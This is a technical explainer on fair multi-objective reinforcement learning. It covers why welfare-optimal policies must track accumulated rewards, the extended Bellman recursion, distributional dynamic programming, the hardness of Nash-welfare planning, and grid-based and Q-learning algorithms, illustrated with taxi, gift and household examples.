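A smaller taxi problem shows the difference between knowing the time and remembering rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left before it must recharge. At each step, it can either serve a ride, which yields (1,0) in A or (0,1) in B, or drive to the other neighbourhood, which yields nothing. The best totals it can reach are (3,0), (1,1) and (0,2), of which (1,1) has the highest Nash welfare.

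To reach (1,1), the taxi must serve a ride in A, drive to B and serve a ride there. It is in A at both of the first two steps and has to do different things, so no deterministic stationary policy works. A randomised one works some of the time. Suppose the taxi serves with probability $p$ whenever it is in A and with probability $q$ whenever it is in B. Only the sequence "serve, drive, serve" gives both neighbourhoods a ride, so expected Nash welfare is

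$$p\,(1-p)\,q ,$$

which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$ and $q=1$, where it equals $\tfrac14$. A clock-dependent policy scores 1 by following the schedule, and the taxi needs no record of its passengers.

Knowing the step number is enough because nothing in this problem is random. The start is known and every action has a certain result, so under a fixed plan the step number determines what each neighbourhood has already received. Randomising cannot improve on the best fixed plan, because the expected welfare of a randomised policy is an average over fixed sequences of actions, and the best of those sequences does at least as well as the average.

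In the $n$-user problem, by contrast, the agent always makes its choice at step 3, whichever user was picked at random. The step number carries no information about that user, so the best clock-dependent policy also earns $1/n$. A clock doesn't help in the gift problem for the same reason.

Many problems lie between these two extremes, with a clock giving the agent a rough idea of past rewards and a record giving it the exact totals. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, describe someone who has to gather fish and firewood before an evening feast. At the river, each step yields a fish with probability 0.1. In the woods, each step yields a piece of wood with probability 0.9. Moving between the two takes one step, and grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility of a run is

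$$u=\min\bigl(\text{fish},\ \lfloor \text{wood}/2\rfloor\bigr).$$

Both objectives belong to one person, but the function has the same form as egalitarian welfare, since it depends on whichever supply runs out first. A schedule such as "fish until three o'clock, then go to the woods" does reasonably well, but counting the fish does better. Suppose the cook is at the river with no wood and five steps left. The table gives the expected utility of each choice if the cook acts as well as possible afterwards.

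| Fish caught so far | Leave for the woods now | Keep fishing for at least one more step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Two | 1.65 | 0.97 |

The place and time are the same in both rows, but the better choice differs. A clock-dependent policy has to make the same choice in both.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé then trained small neural networks on this problem, averaging each result over 16 runs. All the networks received the state and the time step, and those that also received the rewards collected so far did much better. On a randomly generated problem with 100 states, eight actions and four objectives, the extra input made little difference to final performance. The researchers attribute this to the problem's structure, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the rewards are highly randomised. Random variation in the rewards probably averages out in such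 a problem, so the time step alone gives a good estimate of the rewards collected so far.

The utility function in the random problem squared two of the four returns, which encourages large totals more than balanced ones. The results are therefore only weak evidence about fair welfare functions, but they suggest that the value of remembering what each person has received depends on how much the totals vary between runs that reach the same state at the same time.

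Even in the random problem, the networks learned well only when the training signal applied the utility function to past and future rewards together. So a designer who leaves past rewards out of the policy's inputs still needs them for the training signal.

### A good future can be the wrong one

The Bellman equation ranks possible futures without taking past returns into account. Peng and colleagues show how this fails when welfare is the product or geometric mean of two returns. After accumulating returns of (0,10), the agent can choose between future returns of (1,1) and (10,0). The table uses the geometric mean.

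| Future | Welfare of the future alone | Total with the past | Welfare of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | (1,11) | 3.3 |
| (10,0) | 0 | (10,10) | 10 |

The second future makes the two people equal and triples the welfare of the run when added to what they have already received, but it looks worthless on its own because one person gets nothing from it. An agent that discards it for its low score cannot recover it later by adding what each person has already received to the futures that remain.

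This can happen with a less lopsided past too. If the past is $(0,c)$, the products of the two totals are $1+c$ and $10c$, so the second future is better when $c$ exceeds $\tfrac19$. If the past is $(c,0)$, the second future leaves Ben with nothing and the first is always better. A table of values indexed only by state and time therefore cannot rank the two futures correctly for both pasts. Peng and colleagues repair the recursion by making value depend on the accumulated reward vector as well as on state and time.

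### When the past can be ignored

In the gift problem, the $n$-user problem and the fishing problem, chance can bring the agent to the same state at the same time with different reward totals, and no single way of continuing is best for all of those totals. An optimal policy needs some memory of past rewards if it can reach a state where both conditions hold. If either condition is false everywhere, a clock-dependent policy can be optimal. In four common cases, the agent needs no separate record of rewards.

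The first is a linear welfare function, because past rewards then add the same constant to every option. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) adds that the function only needs to be linear over the returns the agent can obtain.

Some welfare functions that look nonlinear are linear over the returns that can occur, so the policy needs no memory. Suppose Ana's return is at least 50 in every possible run and Ben's never exceeds 40. Egalitarian welfare is then always Ben's return, which the agent can maximise as an ordinary reward. The Gini function is also linear over this range. With either function, memory becomes useful only if who is behind can change, or if it is uncertain at the start who will end up behind.

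A policy also doesn't need a record of rewards in a deterministic environment, because a fixed plan can reach each step with only one set of totals. Vamplew and Foale explain this exception by saying that the accumulated reward is the same whenever a given state occurs, but that isn't always true. The robot taxi is in A at the first step with (0,0) and again at the second step with (1,0), although nothing is random. The policy therefore still needs to track the time step unless the state already includes it.

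The starting point must be fixed too. Suppose the gift problem had two starting states, one that always yields (4,0) and one that always yields (0,4), both leading to $s_1$. Every action would have a deterministic result, but if a coin flip chose the starting state, the agent in $s_1$ would face the same difficulty as before and again average 2 without a memory.

Memory is also unnecessary when all rewards arrive at the end. No one has received anything before the last step, so there are no past rewards to remember. The planner can apply $W$ to the final reward vector and treat the result as a single ordinary reward, so the Bellman equation works unchanged.

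However, merely postponing payment doesn't achieve this. Suppose we hold back both gifts until the end of the run. The final reward then depends on who is due the first gift. Since the reward in an MDP may depend only on the current state and action, the state has to record who is due that gift, and the agent still relies on this record.

Finally, the state may already determine what each person has received. If the state in the gift problem included the contents of Ana's and Ben's pockets, $s_1$ would split into two states, and a stationary policy could give the second gift to whoever had empty pockets. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sharing 24 doughnuts among three children. The children eat the doughnuts almost at once, so the state doesn't show how many each child has had, as it would if the doughnuts stayed on their plates.

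Alamdari and colleagues define a status function, which takes a whole history and returns a vector describing how well each person is doing. They call it Markovian if its value depends only on the last state. They point out that even with a Markovian status function, there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, because the way an objective combines the statuses can make the past matter again. With a finite horizon, the policy may also need to track how many steps are left. For example, the cook by the river with two fish should get firewood if five steps are left, but keep fishing if fifty are left.

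If the state doesn't contain the totals, a designer can add a memory to it. Alamdari and colleagues study a memory that has finitely many possible contents and that a fixed rule updates after each step. They prove that such a memory can make the status function Markovian exactly when the function takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal configurations) can recognise the histories that produce it.

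A rule that depends only on who was served last passes this test, since it only has to remember one name. A rule that depends on totals fails if the run has no limit, because the totals can take infinitely many values. A rule that depends only on whether Ana and Ben have had equally many desserts also fails. After Ana has had $k$ cakes in a row, Ben needs exactly $k$ tarts to catch up, so the memory must distinguish every possible $k$.

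Runs of limited length don't have this problem. While the 24 doughnuts are being handed out, there are 2,925 possible combinations of the three children's totals, so a memory with that many states is enough. Alamdari and colleagues note that an agent can often store the totals in practice, because its run ends before the memory fills up.

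## How do accumulated rewards restore dynamic programming?

An agent that stores each person's total reward can plan by treating those totals as part of the state. This augmented state combines the environment's state with the accumulated reward vector and, where needed, the time left. For the household assistant, a stocked shelf with totals of (5,0) and one week to go is one augmented state. The assistant can decide what to buy that week from the augmented state, but not from the shelf alone.

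### The extended Bellman recursion

Peng and colleagues define $V(s,\mathbf R,t)$ as the highest expected welfare the agent can reach from state $s$ if people have received $\mathbf R$ so far and $t$ steps remain. (In earlier formulas $t$ counted steps from the start, but here it counts down.) For a run of $T$ steps,

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(s,\mathbf R,0)&=W(\mathbf R),\\
V(s,\mathbf R,t)&=\max_a\,\mathbb E\bigl[\,V(s',\;\mathbf R+\gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbf r,\;t-1)\,\bigr],
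\end{aligned}
$$

where the average runs over the next state $s'$ and the reward vector $\mathbf r$. The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ discounts the new reward by the number of steps already taken. The ordinary Bellman equation adds each reward to a value. The extended one adds it to the record and applies $W$ only at the end, when the record has become the return vector.

In the gift problem, the planner works backward from the second gift. If Ana got the first one, giving the second to Ben is better, so $V(s_1,(4,0),1)=4$, and by symmetry $V(s_1,(0,4),1)=4$. At $s_0$ the planner averages these two values and gets 4, twice what a stationary policy can achieve.

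The planner has to average welfare over the possible gifts. If it replaced the random first gift with its mean, (2,2), it would calculate final totals of (6,2) or (2,6) and a value of 2. Peng and colleagues point out that mean rewards are enough for a linear objective but not for a nonlinear one. They avoid the problem by assuming that the state and action determine the reward, so only the transitions are random.

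In the household example, suppose the shelf is stocked, two weeks remain, nobody has received anything, and welfare is the geometric mean. The shelf will be stocked again next week with probability 0.9.

| First purchase | Totals | Best second purchase from a stocked shelf | Welfare if stocked | Welfare if bare | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | (5,0) | Tart | 5 | 2.45 | 4.74 |
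| Tart | (0,5) | Cake | 5 | 2.45 | 4.74 |
| Fruit salad | (2,2) | Fruit salad | 4 | 3 | 3.90 |

The assistant should therefore begin with cake or tart. In the second week, any of three purchases from the same stocked shelf can be best, depending on the totals.

### Why the totals are a sufficient record

The recursion is correct only if no other detail of the past, such as the order of the purchases, can improve a decision. Peng and colleagues use induction on the number of steps left to prove that none can. Let $h$ be a history leading to state $s$ with totals $\mathbf R$ and $t$ steps left, and let $V^*(h)$ be the highest expected welfare any history-dependent policy can reach after $h$. Their claim is that $V^*(h)=V(s,\mathbf R,t)$.

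With no steps left, the return vector is $\mathbf R$, so both sides equal $W(\mathbf R)$.

Now suppose the claim holds whenever $t-1$ steps are left. After $h$, the agent takes an action $a$, receives $\mathbf r$ and arrives in $s'$ with totals $\mathbf R'=\mathbf R+\gamma^{T-t}\mathbf r$. By the induction hypothesis, its best expected welfare is then $V(s',\mathbf R',t-1)$, whatever else $h$ contained. By the Markov assumption, the probabilities of $s'$ and $\mathbf r$ depend only on $s$ and $a$. The best expected welfare after choosing $a$ is therefore $\mathbb E[V(s',\mathbf R',t-1)]$, which depends on $h$ only through $s$, $\mathbf R$ and $t$. Maximising this over $a$ gives $V(s,\mathbf R,t)$ by definition. Randomising between actions only averages their values, so it can't do better.

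The proof requires the objective to be an average over runs, because we can compute such an average one step at a time, however nonlinear $W$ is. $W$ doesn't have to be concave, symmetric or even increasing. The proof doesn't cover the welfare of expected returns, which is not an average over runs.

With finitely many actions and a finite horizon, some deterministic policy that depends only on the augmented state therefore maximizes expected welfare. Cake followed by tart and tart followed by cake now share one entry in the planner's table, although the table can still be very large.

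### Keeping time and discounting straight

The best action can depend on how many weeks are left, even when the totals are the same. Suppose the shelf is stocked and the totals are (3,3) in a four-week run. If three weeks of biscuits produced those totals, one week is left. Salad is then better, because it leads to (5,5), with a Nash welfare of 5, while cake leads to (8,3), with about 4.9. If one week of salad and one of biscuits produced them, two weeks are left. Cake is then better, because the assistant can probably follow it with a tart. Its expected welfare is 7.8, compared with 6.96 for salad.

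Peng and colleagues' example doesn't establish their further claim that a policy that ignores the time left can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum. The example uses $W(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2^2$ and a final choice between rewards of $(\varepsilon,M)$ and $(2\varepsilon,0)$. A policy that always chooses $(\varepsilon,M)$ earns at least half the optimum whenever the choice comes up, because $(\varepsilon,M)$ adds half as much to $x_1$ as $(2\varepsilon,0)$ does and never leaves $x_2$ lower.

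A policy that ignores the time left can lose most of the achievable welfare. Suppose Ana is so far ahead that egalitarian welfare equals Ben's return. The agent reaches a state where it can start one of $n$ projects. Project $k$ takes $k$ steps and then gives Ben a reward of $10^k$, or nothing if the run ends first. If the agent arrives with $k$ steps left with probability proportional to $10^{-k}$, a policy that ignores the time left achieves at most $10/(9n)$ of the optimum. With 100 projects, that is about 1%. Fairness plays no part in this loss, since only Ben's return matters.

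Discounting requires past and future rewards to be in the same units, so the recursion above discounts every reward to the start of the run. With $\gamma=0.9$, a cake this week and a tart next week give (5,4.5). An agent that added the tart without discounting it would record (5,5) and treat Ben as fully compensated.

The agent can also convert the past into today's units. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, do this with a quantity called stock, which they update after each reward by

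$$\mathbf c'=\frac{\mathbf c+\mathbf r}{\gamma}.$$

One week after the cake, Ana's stock is 5.56. A tart then counts in full and gives (5.56,5), which is (5,4.5) divided by 0.9. More generally, if $\mathbf G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards (counting from the start again), then

$$\mathbf c_t+\mathbf G_t=\gamma^{-t}\,(\mathbf c_0+\mathbf G_0).$$

Stock plus future return therefore equals the sum of the starting stock and the whole run's return, multiplied by a scaling factor. This scaling doesn't change how the Nash, egalitarian and Gini functions rank outcomes. With these functions and an infinite horizon, the agent also doesn't need a separate clock, because there is no end to count down to and the stock already weights the past correctly relative to the future.

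### Turning welfare into an ordinary reward

Standard solvers for MDPs expect a reward at every step, and the change in welfare can serve as one. Without discounting, let each step pay $W(\mathbf R+\mathbf r)-W(\mathbf R)$. If $\mathbf R_k$ is the accumulated vector after $k$ steps, the payments over a run add up to

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\bigl[W(\mathbf R_{k+1})-W(\mathbf R_k)\bigr]=W(\mathbf R_T)-W(\mathbf R_0),$$

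because every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. $W(\mathbf R_0)$ is the same for every policy, so maximising the expected sum of payments also maximises expected welfare. Each payment depends only on the augmented state and what happens in that step. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP on the augmented state, and a standard solver can handle it.

Under Nash welfare, cake followed by tart yields a reward of 0 and then 5, while two salads yield 2 each. A solver that looks only one week ahead misses the better plan, cake and then tart, because it buys the salad for the higher first-week reward.

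$W$ must be finite at the start. The sum of logarithms ranks deterministic outcomes as Nash welfare does, but it is minus infinity whenever anyone's total is zero, so the scalar rewards are undefined until everyone has received something. Giving everyone a small starting total avoids this but changes the objective slightly.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove a version with discounting. For a function $f$ of the stock, each step pays

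$$\alpha f(\mathbf c')-f(\mathbf c)+(1-\alpha)f(\mathbf 0),$$

and the solver discounts these payments by $\alpha$ instead of $\gamma$. This requires a constant $\alpha$ such that $f(\gamma\mathbf c)=\alpha f(\mathbf c)+(1-\alpha)f(\mathbf 0)$ for every $\mathbf c$. Since $\gamma\mathbf c'=\mathbf c+\mathbf r$, the payment then simplifies to $f(\mathbf c+\mathbf r)-f(\mathbf c)$, which is again the change in welfare. For the geometric mean, the minimum and the Gini function, $\alpha$ equals $\gamma$. For the product of $n$ returns, it equals $\gamma^n$.

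Keramati and Gutkin had already used this reward in a 2011 model of animal behaviour, as Ávila Pires and colleagues note. In that model, an animal earns reward by moving closer to an ideal internal state, for example by eating when hungry.

### From constraints and risk to whole distributions

Researchers added past rewards to the state for other reasons before they did so for fairness. Vamplew and Foale trace the term "augmented state" to Geibel's 2006 work on MDPs with constraints. An agent that must keep its total cost below a limit has to track the cost it has already accumulated. In 1977, Kreps outlined a record similar to stock, and in 2011, Bäuerle and Ott introduced stock itself to control risk.

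Bäuerle and Ott wanted to maximise conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst fraction $\tau$ of runs, such as the worst 5%. For a single return $G$, it equals

$$\max_b\Bigl(b-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\bigl[\max(b-G,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

For a fixed threshold $b$, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below $b$, and how best to do so depends on how much reward it has already collected. A stock that starts at $-b$ keeps track of this. An outer search then finds the best threshold. An extra unit of reward changes the shortfall only when the total is below $b$, much as an extra unit for one of the two people changes egalitarian welfare only when that person has less than the other.

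Ávila Pires and colleagues extended stock to vectors of rewards and to a wider class of objectives. Their method, distributional dynamic programming, stores the whole probability distribution of future returns for each augmented state instead of one value. At each step, it chooses the action for which the objective gives the highest score to the distribution of stock plus future return. Their guarantees rest on three conditions:

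- **Indifference to mixtures.** If one plan does at least as well as another from every augmented state, it must still do at least as well when chance picks the starting point.
- **Indifference to $\gamma$.** Multiplying all returns by the discount factor must not reverse a preference.
- **Lipschitz continuity**, for infinite horizons with discounting. A small shift in the distribution of returns can change the score by at most a fixed multiple of that shift.

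If the objective lacks either form of indifference, the method chooses the wrong action in some MDPs, even when it starts from the optimal distributions. It is not yet known whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary.

For any welfare function, the expected welfare of a random mixture of outcomes is the average of their welfares, but the welfare of their expected returns can differ from that average. Suppose a coin flip picks one of two starting points, and at each the agent can give 10 units to Ana or to Ben. Both choices have a Nash welfare of 0 at either point. Favouring Ana at one point and Ben at the other gives expected returns of (5,5), which have a Nash welfare of 5, while favouring Ana at both gives (10,0), which has a Nash welfare of 0. A planner that solves each augmented state separately finds only ties, so it can't tell the better plan from the worse one.

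Egalitarian and Gini welfare meet all three conditions. Nash welfare, the geometric mean, isn't Lipschitz, because when Ana has something and Ben has nothing, the ratio of the increase in welfare to Ben's gain grows without limit as that gain shrinks. The guarantee for infinite horizons therefore doesn't cover Nash welfare, though the method may still work for it.

Ávila Pires and colleagues construct a failure case in which the objective is the probability of ending with more than zero. The agent can take one unit and end the run, or wait. Waiting one step before taking the unit leaves the probability unchanged, since a discounted unit is still more than zero, so the planner may choose to wait at every step and never collect. This tie doesn't arise under discounted Nash welfare if Ana has a cake and Ben is waiting for a tart, because every week of delay lowers welfare.

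Classic dynamic programming stores a single expected value for each augmented state, so it needs a reward that represents the objective. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no such reward exists unless the objective is an expected utility (an average of some function of the return) and is indifferent to $\gamma$. With a finite horizon, distributional dynamic programming can also handle some objectives that are not expected utilities. Their example scores 1 if the return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. A similar fairness objective would guarantee that nobody ever ends up below some minimum. An expected utility can't represent this guarantee, because it would have to rank a 1% chance of a violation above a guaranteed violation, while the objective scores both at 0.

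In practice this rarely affects the choice of policy. An agent could instead maximise the probability that everyone reaches the minimum, which is an expected utility. If any policy fulfils the guarantee, every policy that maximises this probability does too. If none does, all policies score 0 under the guarantee. Over an infinite discounted horizon, even the theoretical advantage is unproven, because every objective that is indifferent to mixtures and Lipschitz is an expected utility.

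Storing distributions also lets a designer score one policy by several welfare functions without evaluating it again. Tracking stock lets one solution serve many starting values. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent that tries to bring its stock of apples to zero collects three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. Similarly, a household could start the assistant at (5,0) to account for a cake that Ana had before the run began.

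### How small can the record be?

The full vector of totals is always enough, but some welfare functions need less. For a given state and time left, two records $\mathbf R$ and $\mathbf R'$ can share an entry in the planner's table if they rank all future plans in the same way. Under expected welfare they do so if there are constants $a>0$ and $b$ such that, for every future return vector $\mathbf x$,

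$$W(\mathbf R'+\mathbf x)=a\,W(\mathbf R+\mathbf x)+b .$$

Averaging over runs doesn't change $a$ or $b$, so neither affects which plan is best. This condition is also necessary if the agent might face any lottery over futures, because two expected utilities rank all lotteries the same way only when they are related this way. The table lists the record each function requires in addition to the state and the time left.

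| Welfare function | Record needed | Numbers to store for $n$ people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | None | 0 |
| Egalitarian or generalised Gini | Gaps between people's totals | $n-1$ |
| Sum of exponential utilities | Relative weights on people | $n-1$ |
| Nash | Everyone's total | $n$ |

For egalitarian welfare, let $m$ be the smallest total so far. Then

$$\min_i\,(R_i+x_i)=m+\min_i\bigl((R_i-m)+x_i\bigr).$$

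The constant $m$ is the same for every plan, so only the leads $R_i-m$ affect which plan is best. With two people, the assistant needs to track only one number, the difference between their returns, so it can treat (10,7) like (3,0). The same holds for the Gini function, because adding $m$ to everyone's return raises the score by $m$ times the sum of the weights.

Egalitarian welfare requires even less information about past rewards near the end of a run. If nobody can gain more than 5 units in a week and Ana leads by at least $5t$ with $t$ weeks left, Ben can't overtake her. Welfare will then be Ben's return whatever the assistant buys, so all such leads can share one entry, as leads of 5 and 50 do with one week left.

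Storing gaps instead of totals doesn't always save space. If the planner hands out exactly one doughnut at each step, the number of steps so far equals the number of doughnuts handed out, and together with the gaps this determines every child's total. The planner's table then has as many entries as before. In the household, different desserts add different amounts, so the number of steps doesn't determine the combined total, and storing only the gap does merge some entries.

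For Nash welfare, the gaps are not enough. Suppose one week is left and the shelf is stocked. At (3,3) the salad is best, as we saw. At (5,5) a cake is better, since it leads to (10,5), with a welfare of 7.07, while the salad leads to (7,7), with 7. The gap is zero in both cases, but Nash welfare tolerates a larger gap when both people have more. Expanding the product version shows where the totals enter:

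$$(R_1+x_1)(R_2+x_2)=R_1R_2+R_2\,x_1+R_1\,x_2+x_1x_2 .$$

Each person's past total multiplies the other person's future return. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is 1 for both records, so the records can be equivalent only if the scaling factor $a$ is 1. The coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ must then also match, so both totals must be the same. The geometric mean also requires both totals.

With a sum of exponential utilities, past rewards act only as weights on the utilities of people's future rewards. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor doesn't change the ranking of plans, so only the ratios between weights matter. The ratio of two people's weights depends only on the gap between their accumulated rewards, so totals of (10, 5) and (5, 0) lead to the same ranking of future plans.

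With only one person, the weight cancels and the planner needs no record of accumulated rewards. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that, for a single reward over a finite horizon without discounting, dynamic programming can optimise expected utility without such a record only if the utility function is linear or exponential.

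## How hard is a welfare-optimal policy to compute?

Adding accumulated rewards to the state makes dynamic programming work again, but it can make the planner's table enormous. Suppose each person receives 0 or 1 at every step of a 100-step run. Each total is then a whole number from 0 to 100, so $n$ people can have up to $101^n$ accumulated reward vectors for each state of the environment. That is about 1.03 million vectors for three people and about $10^{20}$ for ten.

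Many of these vectors may never occur. If exactly one person receives a unit at each step, the final totals must add up to 100, which leaves 5,151 possible final vectors for three people but still about 4.3 trillion for ten.

Discounting makes many more totals possible. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$, rewards of 0 and 1 act like the binary digits of a person's total, so no two reward sequences give the same total. After 100 steps, one person can have $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different totals. The totals are also all distinct with a discount factor of 0.9. An exact table therefore has to distinguish every sequence of rewards.

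### What the hardness proof rules out

A cleverer algorithm might find the best policy without filling in the whole table. Fan and colleagues prove that for expected Nash welfare, no algorithm can do this efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. They start from the problem of dividing $m$ indivisible items among $n$ users. User $i$ values item $j$ at $u_{ij}$ and values a bundle at the sum of its items, and the task is to find the division with the highest Nash welfare. They turn this into a MOMDP:

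1. Each item is a state, and the environment moves from item 1 to item $m$ whatever the agent does.
2. In each state the agent has $n$ actions, and action $a_i$ gives the item to user $i$.
3. Giving item $j$ to user $i$ yields a reward of $u_{ij}$ for that user and 0 for everyone else.

A run hands out every item, and its return vector lists the values of the users' bundles. The run's Nash welfare therefore equals the division's, so a policy within a given factor of the best yields a division within the same factor of the best. Earlier work showed that, for some constant $\mu>1$, finding a division within a factor $\mu$ of the best is NP-hard. The same therefore holds for finding a policy. Problems with this property are called APX-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimal expected Nash welfare on every MOMDP, even when the environment is deterministic.

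The difficulty comes from finding the best division, not from a need for memory. Each state in the construction occurs exactly once, so a stationary policy can carry out that division.

The theorem leaves open whether an efficient algorithm might guarantee some fixed fraction of the optimum, and Fan and colleagues list the achievable fraction as an open question. The theorem covers the worst case and treats the number of users as part of the input, so problems with few users could be easier. It doesn't apply to the Nash welfare of expected returns, for which Fan and colleagues cite an efficient algorithm. Under that criterion, the agent can toss a coin for an item, which gives the same expected returns as cutting the item in half.

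If the same construction has two users, Ana and Ben, and each item is worth the same to both, the sum of their returns is fixed. Nash, egalitarian and Gini welfare are then all highest when the two bundles are as close in value as possible. An exact planner could therefore decide whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, which is a standard NP-complete problem. That problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. For 100 items, each worth a whole number of units up to 1,000, Ana's total has at most 100,001 possible values, and a planner can easily check them all. When the numbers are too large or too finely divided for this, the planner can round them.

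### Planning on a grid

Peng and colleagues do this in an algorithm called Reward-Aware Value Iteration. They scale the rewards so that each lies between 0 and 1, and choose a grid width $\alpha$. The planner keeps only accumulated reward vectors whose entries are multiples of $\alpha$, and then works backward:

1. With no steps left, the value of each grid point $\mathbf R$ is $W(\mathbf R)$.
2. With $t$ steps left, the planner takes each state, grid point and action, adds the discounted reward to $\mathbf R$, and rounds every person's total down to the nearest multiple of $\alpha$.
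3. It looks up the value of the rounded vector with $t-1$ steps left and averages over the possible next states.
4. It stores the highest average and the action that gives it.

This is the extended Bellman recursion with a rounding step. During a run, the agent updates its record with the same rounding and looks up the stored action.

For $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions, $n$ people and $T$ steps, Peng and colleagues give a running time of

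$$O\!\left(|S|^2\,|A|\,(T/\alpha)^n\right).$$

This seems to omit the loop over time steps, which multiplies the work by roughly $T/(n+1)$. The number of people is still in the exponent, but the number of states is not. By comparison, a search through all histories could take time proportional to $|S|^T$. Entries with the same number of steps left don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can compute them in parallel, which was about 560 times faster than an ordinary 16-core processor in the researchers' experiments.

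### How much does rounding cost?

Rounding to a grid is safe if small changes in people's totals cause only small changes in welfare. Suppose $W$ is increasing and Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that

$$|W(\mathbf x)-W(\mathbf y)|\le L\sum_i|x_i-y_i| .$$

Each rounding lowers a person's recorded total by less than $\alpha$. After $T$ steps, each person's recorded total is less than $T\alpha$ below the true total, so the gaps across all $n$ people add up to less than $nT\alpha$. The recorded welfare of any run therefore never exceeds its true welfare and falls short of it by at most $LnT\alpha$.

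Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected welfare of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected welfare according to the rounded record. The planner finds the policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat J$. If $\pi^*$ is the truly optimal policy, then

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-LnT\alpha .$$

A grid width of $\alpha=\varepsilon/(LnT)$ therefore keeps the loss below $\varepsilon$. Peng and colleagues prove a guarantee for any uniformly continuous $W$, and it gives the same width when $W$ is Lipschitz.

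The paper illustrates the guarantee with $W(\mathbf x)=\sum_i\ln(x_i+1)$, a smoothed version of the logarithm of Nash welfare. Its slope is never more than 1, so $L=1$. With 100 steps, two people and a permitted loss of 0.1, the grid width is 0.0005. Each person then has about 200,000 possible totals, and the planner needs about 40 billion pairs for each state and time step. With three people, it needs about $2.7\times10^{16}$ triples. The algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed number of people, but achieving the guarantee is already impractical for three.

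The bound describes the worst case, but rounding error can come close to it. If every reward is 0.4 and the grid width is 0.5, the planner rounds each reward down to 0, and after 100 steps it has recorded a total of 0 instead of 40. With whole-number rewards and no discounting, a grid width of 1 causes no rounding error.

This formula gives no grid width for Nash welfare, which isn't Lipschitz. If Ana has 100 and Ben has 0.01, their Nash welfare is 1, and rounding Ben's total down to 0 lowers their welfare to 0. If Ben has 50.01 instead, rounding his total down to 50 lowers their welfare by only about 0.007. Since it is never clear in advance who will end a run with almost nothing, a uniform grid has to be fine enough for totals near 0.

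More generally, suppose everyone but Ben has $T$ and the planner rounds away his entire total of $\eta$. The loss is

$$T^{(n-1)/n}\,\eta^{1/n},$$

so keeping it below $\varepsilon$ requires $\eta<\varepsilon^n/T^{n-1}$. For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the rounding error over the whole run must stay below 0.01 with two people, 0.0001 with three and $10^{-8}$ with five. Adding 1 to everyone's total avoids this, but it also makes the planner more willing to leave someone with nothing.

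Peng and colleagues also cover the case where the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. In unfamiliar states, the agent tries whichever action it has used least. Once it has reliable estimates for some states, it plans within that part of the environment. With high probability, it finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon, but exponential in the number of people. They tested the planner but not this extension.

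### Learning with one vector per action

Welfare Q-learning, the algorithm of Fan and colleagues, needs a much smaller table. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the future reward that follows each action in each state, and corrects the estimate after every step. Welfare Q-learning stores a vector $\mathbf Q(s,a)$ with one estimate for each person, so the table has $|S|\times|A|\times n$ numbers, and each additional person adds only $|S|\times|A|$.

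Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $\mathbf r$ and arrives in $s'$. It then makes the update

$$\mathbf Q(s,a)\leftarrow \mathbf Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl[\mathbf r+\gamma\,\mathbf Q(s',a^*)-\mathbf Q(s,a)\bigr],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}W\bigl(\gamma\,\mathbf Q(s',a')\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The update ignores past rewards. The agent uses them only when it chooses an action. If it has taken $k$ steps and people have received $\mathbf R$, it picks the action that maximises $W(\mathbf R+\gamma^k\mathbf Q(s,a))$, apart from occasional random choices for exploration.

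This is enough to solve the gift problem. The table stores (4,0) and (0,4) for the two ways of giving the second gift, and adding the first gift to each shows which one makes the totals equal.

The update can fail when the important choice lies further ahead. In the earlier example, people have already received (0,10) and the agent chooses between (1,1) and (10,0). Suppose the agent can skip that choice by taking a sure (2,2) one step earlier. The update selects (1,1) for the later state, so the agent compares totals of (1,11) and (2,12) and takes the (2,2), for a welfare of 4.9. If it had moved on, it would have chosen (10,0) and reached a welfare of 10.

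The table also stores averages, which is a problem under expected welfare. It records the lottery between (1,0) and (0,1) as (0.5,0.5), so the agent prefers the lottery to a sure (0.4,0.4). Fan and colleagues adopted expected welfare to avoid this kind of choice.

According to Fan and colleagues' convergence theorem, the table converges for any discount factor below 1 and any welfare function. They describe each entry of the final table as the return people can expect if the agent takes the corresponding action and afterwards chooses from the table without considering the past. They say explicitly that the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is close to optimal either.

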